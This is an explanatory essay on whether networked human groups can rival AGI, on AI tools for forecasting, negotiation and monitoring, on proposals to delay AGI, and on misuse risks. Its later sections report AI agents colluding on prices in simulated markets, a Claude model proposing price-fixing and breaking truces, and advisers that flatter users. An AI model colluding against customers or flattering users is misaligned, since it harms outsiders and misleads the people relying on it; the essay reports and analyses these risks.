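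Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, describes the internet as the nervous system of a "global brain", in which people and computers act as neurons. Links that people find useful would grow stronger, so the network would gradually learn to send each problem to whoever could solve it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed a similar global brain, but he expects advanced AI to do much of its thinking. His version would therefore contain AGI and couldn't replace it. Heylighen's depends less on AGI, but we can't predict from the comparison with a brain how well the network would perform on any particular task.

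### Hospitals and crosswords

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* points out that a hospital can treat far more illnesses than any one doctor. Organisations excel when they can split a task into many human-sized pieces, as AISafety.info explains with the example of a company designing every part of a smartphone. But no number of people could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity.

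AI Impacts also lists older experiments that compared groups with individuals. In one from 1938, groups did better at solving crosswords but not at making them. This may be because solvers can work on different corners and check each other's answers, whereas a new puzzle has to fit together as a whole. In a 1952 experiment with puzzles like twenty questions, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

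A commenter on the AI Impacts article argues that corporations are not superintelligent because outsiders can often see their mistakes. For example, a share price may jump when a company fires its chief executive, which suggests that investors had already seen the problem. A superintelligent company would make few mistakes that outsiders could see.

### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part in the "World" team, which chose its moves by vote. Four young players recommended moves, and others posted their analysis on a public forum. One of the four, 15-year-old Irina Krush, combined much of this analysis, and the team usually followed her advice. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but he said he had put more effort into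 this game than into any other.

The World played far better than most of its members could have alone. They could easily divide the work of analysing a position, because each person could explore a different line of play. Choosing a move was harder to divide, since it had to fit the plan behind the earlier ones, and the team relied heavily on Krush for this. Near the end of the game, her analysis of an important move reached the website too late to guide the vote, and the World chose a weaker one. The team also needed about a day for each decision, whereas a free chess program on a modern phone would probably beat both sides while taking only seconds per move.

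### The Polymath projects

The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked in January 2009 whether a large group could solve a research problem together on a blog. He chose a theorem that already had a difficult proof and invited readers to look for a simpler one. After about six weeks and hundreds of comments, he announced that they had probably succeeded. Only about 27 people had contributed to the main discussion, so the group was more like a good research seminar than a crowd of thousands.

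A later Polymath project shows more clearly which parts of mathematical work a group can share. Mathematicians had long suspected that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer who had worked alone for years, proved that infinitely many pairs differ by less than 70 million. Polymath participants then improved different parts of his argument and reduced the bound to 4,680. James Maynard, working separately, found a new method that lowered it to 600. The group adopted his method and reached 246.

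The group was very good at improving an argument, but the two biggest advances came from individuals. The blog still helped because it let everyone see Maynard's idea and build on it within months. Groups like this can speed up mathematics a great deal even if they rarely produce the central insight.

### Amateurs with chess computers

An online chess tournament in 2005 let people use computers and play in teams. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, beating grandmasters who also had computer help. They were good at deciding which positions to examine and which program to trust. Kasparov concluded that a good process could matter more than a strong player or a strong machine.

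People and programs did complement each other here, but it didn't last. As the programs improved, they made fewer mistakes that a person could spot, and human changes became more likely to make a move worse. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days, nearly every top-level game now ends in a draw, although draws hide small differences in skill. Chess's fixed rules and clear goal also make it unusually hard for people to keep an advantage. Still, anyone who expects mixed teams to stay ahead in another field should explain what people will keep adding as the machines get better.

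### Why adding people stops helping

If 1,000 people each speak for one minute, the meeting lasts almost 17 hours. Splitting them into small groups shortens the meeting, but each person hears only a fraction of what the others say. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, which is 10 pairs in a group of 5 and about 12.5 million in a group of 5,000. Organisations avoid most of these conversations by passing summaries up a hierarchy. If each summary keeps 80% of what matters, only about a third remains after five levels.

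Some work also has to happen in order. Suppose a project would take one person 100 days, and 10 of those days consist of steps that nobody can share or start early. With n equally able people and no communication costs, it takes

days needed = 10 + 90/n

Suppose a project would take one person 100 days, and 10 of those days are work that can't be divided. Nine people could finish it in 20 days and 90 people in 11, but even a million people couldn't finish in less than 10. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. A single mind that worked a hundred times faster than a person would need one day.

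Finding insights is a slightly different problem. If each of 10,000 people independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the key idea, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Connecting more people therefore helps when some of them could find the idea and others can recognise it, but not when the idea is beyond everyone. Too much early discussion may also lead everyone to pursue the same approach.

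Science might show how quickly these limits take effect. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, the same reading group's guide to the next chapter, estimated that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organisation, since nobody can read most of what other scientists write. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One said experiments on graphene, a one-atom-thick form of carbon, had become far harder within a few years of the first simple ones. The estimate is informal, and the decline fits either explanation. Better networks could bring enormous gains if poor organisation is the main cause, but the gains will be smaller if the remaining problems are harder.

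### AI systems can form groups too

Better coordination would also help AI systems. In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo considers AGI as a group of AI systems working together. Even a company that trained only one such system would have good reasons to run many copies and let them share what they learned. Ngo's later essay, *AGI safety from first principles*, also discusses how AI systems could learn from each other and improve how they are trained.

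Raising and educating an engineer takes more than twenty years, but a company with enough computers can copy a trained AI system quickly. The copies can also exchange long documents much faster than people can read them. Forecasting systems already split a question among several runs of a model, and nearly every method for combining human judgements can also combine AI judgements. An invention that made groups of people ten times better at coordinating might improve coordination among AI systems just as much.

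In the comments on his essay, Ngo argued that differences in intelligence between AI systems would probably matter more than easier coordination. People could be at a disadvantage in both intelligence and coordination.

In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, the network scientist Petter Holme doubts that collective intelligence keeps growing with group size, whether the members are people or AI agents. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much each extra copy adds. A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* doubts that a billion copies of GPT-5 would add up to a single coherent superintelligence.

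These are good reasons not to assume that a million copies are a million times as capable. But shared mistakes do less harm when the copies work on different parts of a task, and developers can combine models from different companies. Groups of people communicate and learn more slowly than AI copies, so they would need a large advantage to compensate. Their variety of experience is the best candidate, but an AI system can use much of that experience once people write it down.

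### Does the group have to win?

Supporters can reply that people and machines can work together. In the discussion of *SRG 4*, one reader argued that a team of people with steadily improving specialised AI has no upper limit to its intelligence, and that such teams could keep AI development under control. Another objected that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The first reader largely agreed but thought the machines would still need human initiative and creativity.

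This is the best version of the claim, but it leads to a dilemma. If the machines can do nearly all the cognitive work, the team includes AGI rather than replacing it. If they can't, people have to do the rest at human speed. If people keep a tenth of the work and have to do it in sequence, even infinitely fast machines could make the team only ten times faster than people working without them. That would be a major achievement and might be enough for many purposes, but it falls well short of what an AI system without that bottleneck could do.

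People may still want to keep that tenth for themselves when the decision depends on preference, such as whose fields to flood. Rosenberg is right that people should stay in the system for such decisions, but this is an argument about who should decide, not who is most intelligent.

People could also give up the goal of superintelligence. If governments prevented anyone from building AGI, networked groups would only have to cure more diseases or prevent more floods than today's institutions do, not compete with AGI. The hospital and the Polymath projects make that quite plausible. Without such a ban, Bostrom's assessment still looks right. Better networks can make people considerably more capable, but no experiment so far comes close to showing that networks could replace AGI.

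## Should collective intelligence be strengthened before AGI is built?

Better collective judgement might help societies handle the arrival of AGI, even if groups of people can't replace it. Supporters of this idea make two claims. One is that AGI should wait until groups make better decisions. The other is that people should speed up efforts to improve group decision-making now, while AI companies keep developing AGI.

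A few programmers with some money can build a forecasting tool, but delaying AGI takes power over every company and government that could build it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt make the general point in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought: people can usually speed up a helpful technology on their own, while delaying a harmful one more often requires a consensus. However, the people who build a tool can't force a government to use it.

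Delaying AGI until groups decide better also requires some way to tell when the delay should end. Douglas (2025), in *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, argues that if a society became good enough at understanding its situation, coordinating and steering its institutions, it could largely eliminate the risk of destroying itself. A commenter replied that the work of improving these abilities would never be finished. Douglas agreed that a more realistic goal is a tipping point after which society can keep solving new problems. Neither offers a test for having reached that point, so a government that banned AGI until then wouldn't know when to lift the ban. A fixed end date would be easier to enforce, but it wouldn't depend on how well groups decide.

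### The case for better judgement

Lukas Finnveden argues in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) that most of the risk of human extinction, or of AI taking control from people, comes from "unforced errors". Hardly anyone powerful wants either outcome, but many underestimate the danger. He says he would more than halve his estimate of the probability of an AI takeover if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. This is one person's judgement, but it explains why he thinks better information could matter so much.

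Some conflicts come from what people want rather than from mistaken beliefs. *Epistemics and coordination*, a 2026 essay that mostly supports this work, notes that some people would rather see everyone die than see an enemy country win. Others would accept a serious risk of catastrophe for a chance that AI will soon produce medicines that save them or their families. Better forecasts could show these people what they are risking but might not change what they want.

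*Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) argues more generally that collective intelligence would help against pandemics, wars and dangerous AI, because the response to each depends on how well groups work together. It compares collective intelligence to a tightrope walker's balancing pole, which helps against every gust of wind, including those that are hard to predict.

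Whether a general improvement in decisions is worth more than eliminating one specific danger depends on how much it reduces each risk. Suppose a country faces five unrelated catastrophes, each with a 2% chance of happening this decade. Eliminating one removes about 2 percentage points of risk. Decisions good enough to cut every risk by a quarter would remove about 2.5 points, and might also help with a sixth danger that nobody has thought of. If they cut every risk by only a tenth, they would remove 1 point, and specialists working on a single danger could easily do more.

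Yang and Sandberg expect the benefits to come from prediction and adaptation. Their examples of prediction include forecasting tournaments and the small networks of scientists who warned about lead pollution and damage to the ozone layer. Adaptation means finding and spreading solutions during a disaster. In one experiment, teams had to find ten weather balloons placed around the United States. The winning team found them all within nine hours by rewarding people for recruiting useful searchers as well as for finding balloons.

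Everyone on a team searching for balloons has the same goal. Yang and Sandberg hope that conflicting aims can be a strength too, and point to fish in a shoal, each of which prefers a slightly different direction. But the fish differ mainly because each has sensed something different, whereas two governments competing to lead in AI may have the same information and still want opposite things. Yang and Sandberg also acknowledge that most research on collective intelligence uses routine tasks, and that researchers still need to check whether its findings hold in urgent, high-stakes situations.

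AI makes this question more urgent because it could leave less time for decisions. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, an article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2025) suggests that AGI could compress a century of progress into a decade, so governments might have only months to make decisions that once took years. She proposes a form of differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. People can rarely stop a technology from being invented, but they may be able to change the order in which technologies arrive.

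Qureshi cites the COVID-19 vaccines as evidence that there is room to speed things up. Researchers had proven the underlying mRNA technology by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020. The last stage of development can take less than a year once a crisis creates demand, but that doesn't help if the crisis leaves no time to respond.

### Three proposed tools

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes 19 tools that AI might soon make possible. One of them, "ambient superforecasting", would let a person type in a question, as with a search engine, and get back a probability as good as a superforecaster's. FutureSearch's five-minute, $8 forecasts are already close to this on ordinary questions. But a minister is more likely to ask whether AI companies would move abroad if the government required safety audits, and AI forecasters seem weakest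 on conditional questions like this.

Another proposal is automated negotiation. Suppose two AI companies would both like to postpone their next models. The first would wait up to four months if the second waited at least three, and the second would wait up to five if the first waited at least two. Neither wants to reveal its limit, in case the other takes advantage. If each gave its terms to a neutral AI system in confidence, the system could propose a four-month wait, which suits both, and then delete everything the companies had told it. The companies might still lie about their limits to get a better deal.

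They would also need to know that the other side was keeping its promise, and confidential monitoring is meant to show this. An AI inspector could check a data centre's records and report only whether the owner had trained a model above the agreed size. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest such an inspector could protect sensitive information better than the alternatives, so some agreements that now fail for lack of trust might succeed. But each side would first have to believe that the inspector's software worked as its makers claimed and that nobody had hidden a second data centre.

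Other proposals build on systems that already exist. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) imagines extending Community Notes to misleading content anywhere on the internet.

### Will the tools arrive in time?

A tool can improve a decision only if people are using it by then:

date the tool works + time needed to adopt it < date of the decision

One claim would help meet this condition by delaying AGI, and the other by strengthening collective intelligence sooner, through faster development and better-prepared users.

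Estimates of when AGI will arrive vary widely. In a May 2026 interview with Qureshi, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, described scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a decades-long plateau in AI progress. The illustrative table below uses the start of 2029 for the short case and the start of 2045 for the long one, and assumes that the important decisions have to be made by those dates. All the dates and durations for the tools are invented.

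| Tool | Works from | Time to adopt | In use by | If AGI comes in 2029 | If AGI comes in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting service for one ministry | 2027 | 1 year | 2028 | 1 year early | 17 years early |
| Fact-checking across the internet | 2028 | 3 years | 2031 | 2 years late | 14 years early |
| Monitoring for a treaty between two governments | 2030 | 5 years | 2035 | 6 years late | 10 years early |

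If AGI is a long way off, all of the tools will be ready before it even if nobody hurries. If AGI is close, only a tool that almost exists already and has few users will be ready in time. Extra effort therefore matters most for tools that would otherwise arrive shortly after AGI.

Supporters often say that a small head start could be crucial, and *Epistemics and coordination* gives three months as an example. Three months matters only if the tool would otherwise arrive slightly too late, so its value depends on how close the timing is likely to be. If the tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from five years too early to five years too late, gaining three months makes the difference in 2.5% of cases. If the range is only one year either way, the figure is 12.5%. Those chances could justify a good deal of work when the stakes are very high, but in most cases the head start would make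 no difference to whether the tool arrived in time.

Decisions about AI have different deadlines. Governments are already deciding whether to require audits of AI companies, and only today's tools can help with that. Other decisions, such as how to share the wealth that AGI produces, may come later, so a tool that isn't ready for the earlier decisions could still be useful. But it would be too late to prevent a catastrophe during AGI's development.

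### Tools that need advanced AI

The best tools for strengthening collective intelligence may require AI that becomes available only shortly before AGI. Suppose a treaty-monitoring system needs a model that becomes available a year before AGI. If engineers then take six months to build the system and governments take two years to adopt it, it will be in use 18 months after AGI, whether AGI comes in 2029 or 2045. A delay would help only if it came after companies had built the useful model and before they built AGI, because stopping all progress today would also postpone the tool.

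Preparation could solve the problem without delaying AGI. Engineers could test a weaker version first, and governments could agree on the rules in advance. If that cut the process to six months once the model was available, the system would be in use half a year before AGI. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend this kind of work, including collecting data, designing interfaces and persuading institutions to get ready.

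Much can also be done with existing AI. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* questions the need to wait for AGI when many of the building blocks are already available. A commenter on Douglas's essay similarly points out that Community Notes, perhaps the most successful recent example, began with fairly simple algorithms.

Douglas thinks the tools that need the most advanced AI also need the fewest users. A 2025 model might be good enough for tools everyone has to use, while an agreement between governments might require a better model but involve only a few people. This is a good reason not to abandon the short case, but even a few users may be slow to adopt the tools if they are cautious officials in two rival governments.

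Some of this effort will be wasted. A specialised tool may take a year to build, and the next general-purpose model may then do the same job with a simple instruction. Finnveden therefore favours work that stays useful as models improve, such as generating large sets of forecasting questions and finding out which kinds of argument help people reach the truth. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that even a short-lived tool can be worth building if it helps during a critical period.

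Another objection is that companies may build the tools anyway. Qureshi accepts this for profitable uses, such as forecasts for financial traders, but expects less commercial interest in predicting other things or in reasoning about ethics. The objection has grown stronger for ordinary forecasting since she wrote, because startups now compete to build forecasting systems, and a lone developer won the 2026 Metaculus Cup ahead of several of them. People who want to make a difference should probably work on conditional forecasts, monitoring and adoption rather than ordinary forecasting.

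Supporters disagree on how many people should do this work. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want about 30% of people working on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) to make it a focus now, and perhaps more than half later. Qureshi suggests a few hundred people, because the field is young and some projects could do harm. Her figure seems more sensible until there is evidence that a few tools improve real decisions.

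### Would better tools speed up AI?

Work on these tools could attract money and talent to AI in general, or make AI systems better at dangerous tasks. Qureshi worries, for example, that a system trained to forecast well may also become better at planning.

A project that speeds up both a tool and AGI gains time only if it speeds up the tool more. If it brings the tool forward by six months and AGI forward by one, people have five more months to use the tool before AGI. If it brings both forward by six months, they have no extra time to use the tool and less time for other safety work. Qureshi expects the effect on AGI to be tiny because companies already spend billions of dollars on AI. That is plausible for a small charity's fact-checking tool, but less plausible for an AI company that uses the same methods to help its models plan research.

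Finnveden gives a reason to think that helpful abilities will lag unless people make a special effort. He distinguishes understanding the world, as in forecasting or policy analysis, from building new technology. Builders usually get clearer feedback. Tests can show whether a program works, but it can take years to find out whether a policy worked, and people may still disagree about it for political reasons. AI systems therefore learn to build more easily than they learn to advise. Question sets and records of past mistakes could help with advice in particular, so projects that produce them are the least likely to speed up building and advising equally.

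### The internet was supposed to help too

A commenter on Douglas's essay compares these hopes with earlier ones for the internet. He says someone who heard about the internet in 1980 would have expected it to do more for coordination and sensible decisions than today's language models could. In practice, the internet made things both better and worse. The hope was not foolish, since Nielsen was still very optimistic about the web in 2008.

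Another reader, who has been online since the early 1990s, remembers the early internet as surprisingly cooperative. The reader blames its later decline on companies that measured how long people stayed on a site and learned that anger kept them there. Language models could develop the same problem, and this reader already sees signs of it in models that flatter their users.

Both readers are offering recollections and opinions, not measurements. If the second reader is right, though, it matters a great deal what a tool's makers reward it for. If a company improves an AI adviser by counting how often people come back, the adviser will learn to please them. Scoring it on whether its forecasts come true gives it a better chance of making them wiser. The internet hosted systems that could make people wiser, such as Wikipedia and Polis, but systems designed to hold attention reached far more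 people.

Douglas also expects current models to make things better and worse, but he sees some advantages over the internet. The heads of AI companies are more worried about causing a disaster than the heads of social media companies were. A few organisations control the most powerful AI, which may make it easier to steer. Much also depends on informing a small number of powerful people, which is easier than improving everyone's judgement. AI company leaders publicly asked for limits in 2026, which supports his first point. Concentrated control is a more doubtful advantage, because it also makes the tools easier to misuse.

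### Will institutions listen?

Qureshi's examples of bad decisions include governments ignoring climate scientists for decades and responding poorly to early warnings about COVID-19. These examples partly count against her proposal, because the warnings already existed. Better forecasts would have helped only if those governments had been willing to act on them.

*Epistemics and coordination* doubts that even the best startup would do much for democratic oversight or relations between countries, since these processes are designed to resist technological fads. It also says people are right to be suspicious when a seemingly faultless argument leads to a strange conclusion, because many groups have used convincing arguments to get their way. Even an enthusiast like Scott Alexander reacted this way to the AI forecasts about a US–China treaty.

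Advocates could start with a smaller audience. Finnveden wants to show AI companies and governments early what good AI advice can do, so that they invest in it before the most important decisions. A commenter on *Epistemics and coordination* would focus on the US executive branch and members of Congress, and considers robust democratic oversight too hard to achieve. The essay's author replies that democratic oversight is harder but still worth pursuing. The author has the stronger case on questions of preference, because a well-informed president can't settle what other people should have to accept.

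Finnveden also suggests adopting a new method before anyone knows what answers it will give, because people are reluctant to hear bad news and are keener on a method while they expect it to support their beliefs. A ministry could promise, before seeing any forecasts, to publish them for all its large projects and to give its reasons whenever it goes against one. Taiwan's Join platform works partly because officials have to respond to popular proposals, and a similar rule would make forecasts harder to ignore. Getting such a rule passed would add to the adoption time.

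### Can AGI be delayed?

If AGI could be delayed by ten years, even the slowest tool in the table would be in use before AGI arrived in the short case. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a delay of this length. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments hold it back until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready.

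Their plan depends on a deal between the two countries that each can verify. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast summary, people would use the extra years to make AI systems reliably follow human intentions, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. But any work on improving institutions would take place during a decade of rapid economic change. By the mid-2030s in this scenario, the economy grows about twofold each year and just 8% of Americans still have paid jobs.

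AI companies and their staff also began asking for a slower pace in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for ways to slow AI if necessary (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day.

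Governments were less enthusiastic. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* describes mixed reactions from policymakers around the world. China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. At the end of September, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that left them to police themselves.

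On 30 November the companies asked again. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, reports that Amodei proposed independent audits, a 60-to-90-day pause before a company can use a new model to develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and startups can't. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws.

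The companies can also slow down on their own, but only a little. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller research projects continued. A six-week delay at one company hardly changes when AGI arrives if its rivals keep working.

A common argument against an American slowdown is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American progress. A slowdown would leave them less to copy. The article concludes that with limits on computing power, the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. If this is right, the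 United States could delay AGI somewhat without an agreement, though a few months would be easier to justify than ten years.

ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would make companies test finished models for longer before releasing them. This might protect the public, but it wouldn't slow AI progress inside the companies. It could also make the timing problem worse, because outsiders who build tools for governments or citizens would wait longer for the best models. The reprinted Axios article says many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic already believe that their strongest internal models can't be released safely. The companies might then have much better advice than the governments that are supposed to oversee them.

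For now, people who want to improve collective intelligence can't count on a long delay. The companies' requests show that a delay is less far-fetched than it seemed, but they haven't led to any new US law, and a ten-year delay would also require China to take part. It makes more sense to build the tools alongside AI, starting with those that work with current models and that someone is willing to use.

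The tools might also help bring about a delay. Goldhaber argues in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* that if people had AI advisers that deserved their trust and shared standards of reasoning, the advisers would warn against runaway AI development if it was dangerous, and people could coordinate around that advice. But the advisers would first have to win the trust of rival governments, which may take longer than building them. Sacks's and China's objections are also mainly about who would gain from a slowdown, so a more accurate forecast of the danger wouldn't answer them. A monitoring system that both the United States and China trusted might do more to reassure China, because it could check whether American companies had slowed down too.

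## Could better tools for reasoning and coordination do harm?

A system that helps rival governments reach an agreement could also help rival companies fix prices or a few officers plan a coup. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives more familiar examples of harmful cooperation, such as criminals using online reputation systems to trade with strangers and students sharing answers during an exam. Societies forbid such cooperation because it harms people outside the group.

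### A deal that gains 10 and costs 15

Suppose three bus companies serve the same town. If they agree to raise fares, their combined profit rises by £10,000 a week. Passengers lose £15,000 a week, because they pay more for the journeys they still make and give up others that were worth the old fare. The town as a whole loses £5,000 a week. But an AI negotiator that looked for deals acceptable to all its clients would recommend this one, because its clients are the companies, not the passengers.

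Bringing the passengers into the negotiation wouldn't fully solve the problem. They could offer the companies £12,000 a week to keep fares down, and both sides would prefer that to the price-fixing deal. But the passengers would then be paying for the low fares they already had, and the companies would have a reason to invent new threats. A ban on price-fixing avoids both problems.

### Landlords and pricing agents

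The software company RealPage shows how firms might coordinate without meeting. Landlords entered data about their flats into its software, which recommended rents. Renters and government lawyers alleged that the recommendations drew on confidential data from competing landlords. According to Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up*, the company's settlement with the US Justice Department bars it from marketing software that uses such data if the data is less than a year old or relates to active leases. The settlement also puts RealPage under a court-appointed monitor. Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* that a judge approved the settlement in May 2026. RealPage admitted no liability. A critic in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* said the deal would encourage algorithmic price-fixing elsewhere.

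AI systems that set prices may be able to keep them high without a shared adviser. If two sellers both keep their prices high, each might earn £10 a week. If one undercuts the other, it might earn £15 for one week, until the other responds, and £6 a week after that. It gains £5 once but loses £4 in every later week, so undercutting is worthwhile only if the seller cares little about the future. This deterrent works only if sellers can detect undercutting.

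*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market. The agents used the language model DeepSeek-R1, with instructions to maximise profit over either a long period ("patient") or a short one.

| Competing sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
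| Two patient agents using models of different sizes | 21% |
| A patient agent and a simpler learning program | 2% or 8%, depending on the version |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion was fragile in some of these markets, but many real markets have fewer than five sellers. The third row gives some support for restricting data, which the RealPage settlement does. However, the experiment restricted only one seller's data, and the settlement applies to everyone who uses the software.

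Other AI agents have proposed price-fixing outright. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts that Claude Opus 4.6 suggested common prices to its rivals in a simulated vending-machine business run by the company Andon Labs. The model's successor, Claude Opus 5, noted that price-fixing could break US law but later moved towards similar schemes. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with other sellers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

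Better coordination tools could harm customers by helping companies keep agreements not to compete on price. An AI inspector that could assure two governments that neither was breaking an agreement on data centres could also assure two companies that neither was undercutting the other.

### Which tools favour defence?

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes six tools meant to help society more than they help people who want to exploit it. Two of them, automated negotiation and confidential monitoring, work much as described in the previous section. A third would interview up to 300 people privately, map their disagreements and revise a proposal until it had broad support. Another would settle disputes cheaply and allow appeals to human judges.

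A fifth tool, background networking, would introduce strangers who want compatible things. This could help scattered passengers find each other. But if many people can see what users want, governments and companies can spy on them. Hiding that information from everyone would let criminals find partners unobserved. Forethought suggests limiting who can see which data, but says it is unsure how best to solve the problem.

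The last of the six most clearly favours defence. AI would compare an institution's internal records with its public statements and report any mismatch to an oversight body, while keeping most of the records private. Forethought's example is the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted hundreds of people in a scandal over an IT system. A similar check might expose companies that secretly fix prices, though the companies could feed it false records.

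Forethought also describes software that would read a constitution or a company's rules, find ways to abuse them and suggest fixes. The weaknesses it found would also help someone who wanted to seize control, so Forethought wants the software to be transparent and widely available.

Forethought concedes that coordination tools could help AI companies collude against everyone else, or help a small group plot a coup. The tools could also make people more selfish, if automated deals replace arrangements that reward decent behaviour. Forethought isn't yet confident which designs are best, but considers the misuse risk low for open facilitation and for widely available software that checks rules. Its main reply is that someone will probably build these tools anyway, perhaps with less care. That is a good reason to work on open facilitation, but a weaker one to speed up confidential negotiation,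 because price-fixing groups need secrecy.

### Can outsiders organise too?

If everyone gets better at cooperating, the victims of a harmful agreement can use the same tools to fight it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* hypothesizes that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill usually do more good than harm. One argument is that improvements in making threats tend to cancel out when both sides have them, while improvements in cooperation add up. Another is that large, inclusive groups seem to have outperformed small, parasitic ones.

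The bus example shows what this reply requires. If there are 15,000 passengers, each loses £1 a week, while each company gains more than £3,000. If campaigning takes £2 worth of each passenger's time a week, hardly anyone will bother. If a new tool cuts that to 10p, the passengers can protect £15,000 a week with £1,500 worth of time. Even then, each passenger would still save the £1 if the others did the work.

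The passengers would also have to find out about the agreement, have tools about as good as the companies', and act before the damage was permanent. And they would need a way to stop the agreement, such as a court, an election or a rival bus service.

American renters began suing RealPage and landlords in 2022. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website, says the settlement covers leases going back to October 2018. In October 2026 a judge approved payments of $359.9 million by 41 landlords, who deny wrongdoing. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that the case against RealPage itself continues. The settlement covers millions of renters. If five million claimed equal shares, each would get about $72 before legal costs. The renters did organise, but they needed four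 years and an independent court. After a coup, people might have neither, so the reply is much less reassuring about seizures of power than about prices.

### Who gets the best advice first?

A tool for reasoning can shift power even if nobody uses it to form a secret agreement. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that AI will do more and more of the work of building these tools, so whoever can pay for the most computing power could soon build the best ones. They could use the better information to gain money or political influence, which would help them stay ahead.

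For example, a ruling party with far better forecasts than its opponents might predict which opposition alliance was about to form and prevent it. The party wouldn't need to publish any false claims, and the opposition might never learn that the forecasting system existed.

Companies could gain a similar advantage, but on a public market it may not last once others have such systems too. Their trades also move the price, which reveals some of what they know. A government acting on secret advice doesn't reveal the forecast this way, so unequal access is probably more dangerous in politics than in trading.

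### How public judgement could improve or decline

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026) argues that early differences in the quality of these tools could grow. People with good information are better at recognising good tools, which then give them better information, while people with poor information find it harder to tell which tools to trust. The paper gives the Scientific Revolution as an example of good reasoning reinforcing itself and, as an example of decline, a cult that persuades members to cut off the friends and relatives who might correct them.

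AI adds another feedback loop, because models learn partly from text that earlier models wrote. Suppose 4% of what people write about a subject is wrong, and each new model repeats the errors in its training text and adds 2 percentage points of its own. If AI writes half of the training text, the models' error rate settles at 8%. If AI writes nine tenths, it settles at 24%. But if fact-checkers remove half of the models' errors before publication, the error rate in published AI text settles at about 2% even when AI writes nine tenths of the training text, which is lower than the rate in human writing. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the error rate can depend on fact-checking.

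Whether these tools do harm also depends on users' habits. If early AI systems cite evidence and admit doubt, people may come to expect this and buy systems that do it. But a mediocre system that becomes popular first may keep users' trust and recommend itself over better ones. People who prefer their own system's version of events could end up rarely meeting anyone who disagrees.

These loops are limited because propaganda has always needed willing helpers and people learn to distrust sources that mislead them. Forethought worries that automation could replace the helpers and that AI may change faster than people can adapt. Its evidence is mainly historical comparisons and hypothetical scenarios, so the direction of the loops is plausible but their strength is unknown. The danger should be smallest in forecasting, where people can check predictions against events, and greatest on questions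 such as whether an AI system is conscious, where people can easily mistake a satisfying answer for a true one.

### Advisers that flatter

An AI adviser that tells its users what they want to hear could push them further apart, even if everything it tells them is true. Suppose two residents put the chance that a dam will fail at 40% and 60%. There are four independent pieces of evidence, two that each double the odds of failure and two that each halve them. An honest adviser would show both residents all four, leaving their estimates unchanged. If a flattering adviser shows each resident only the two that support their existing view, the first resident's estimate falls to 14% and the second's rises to 86%.

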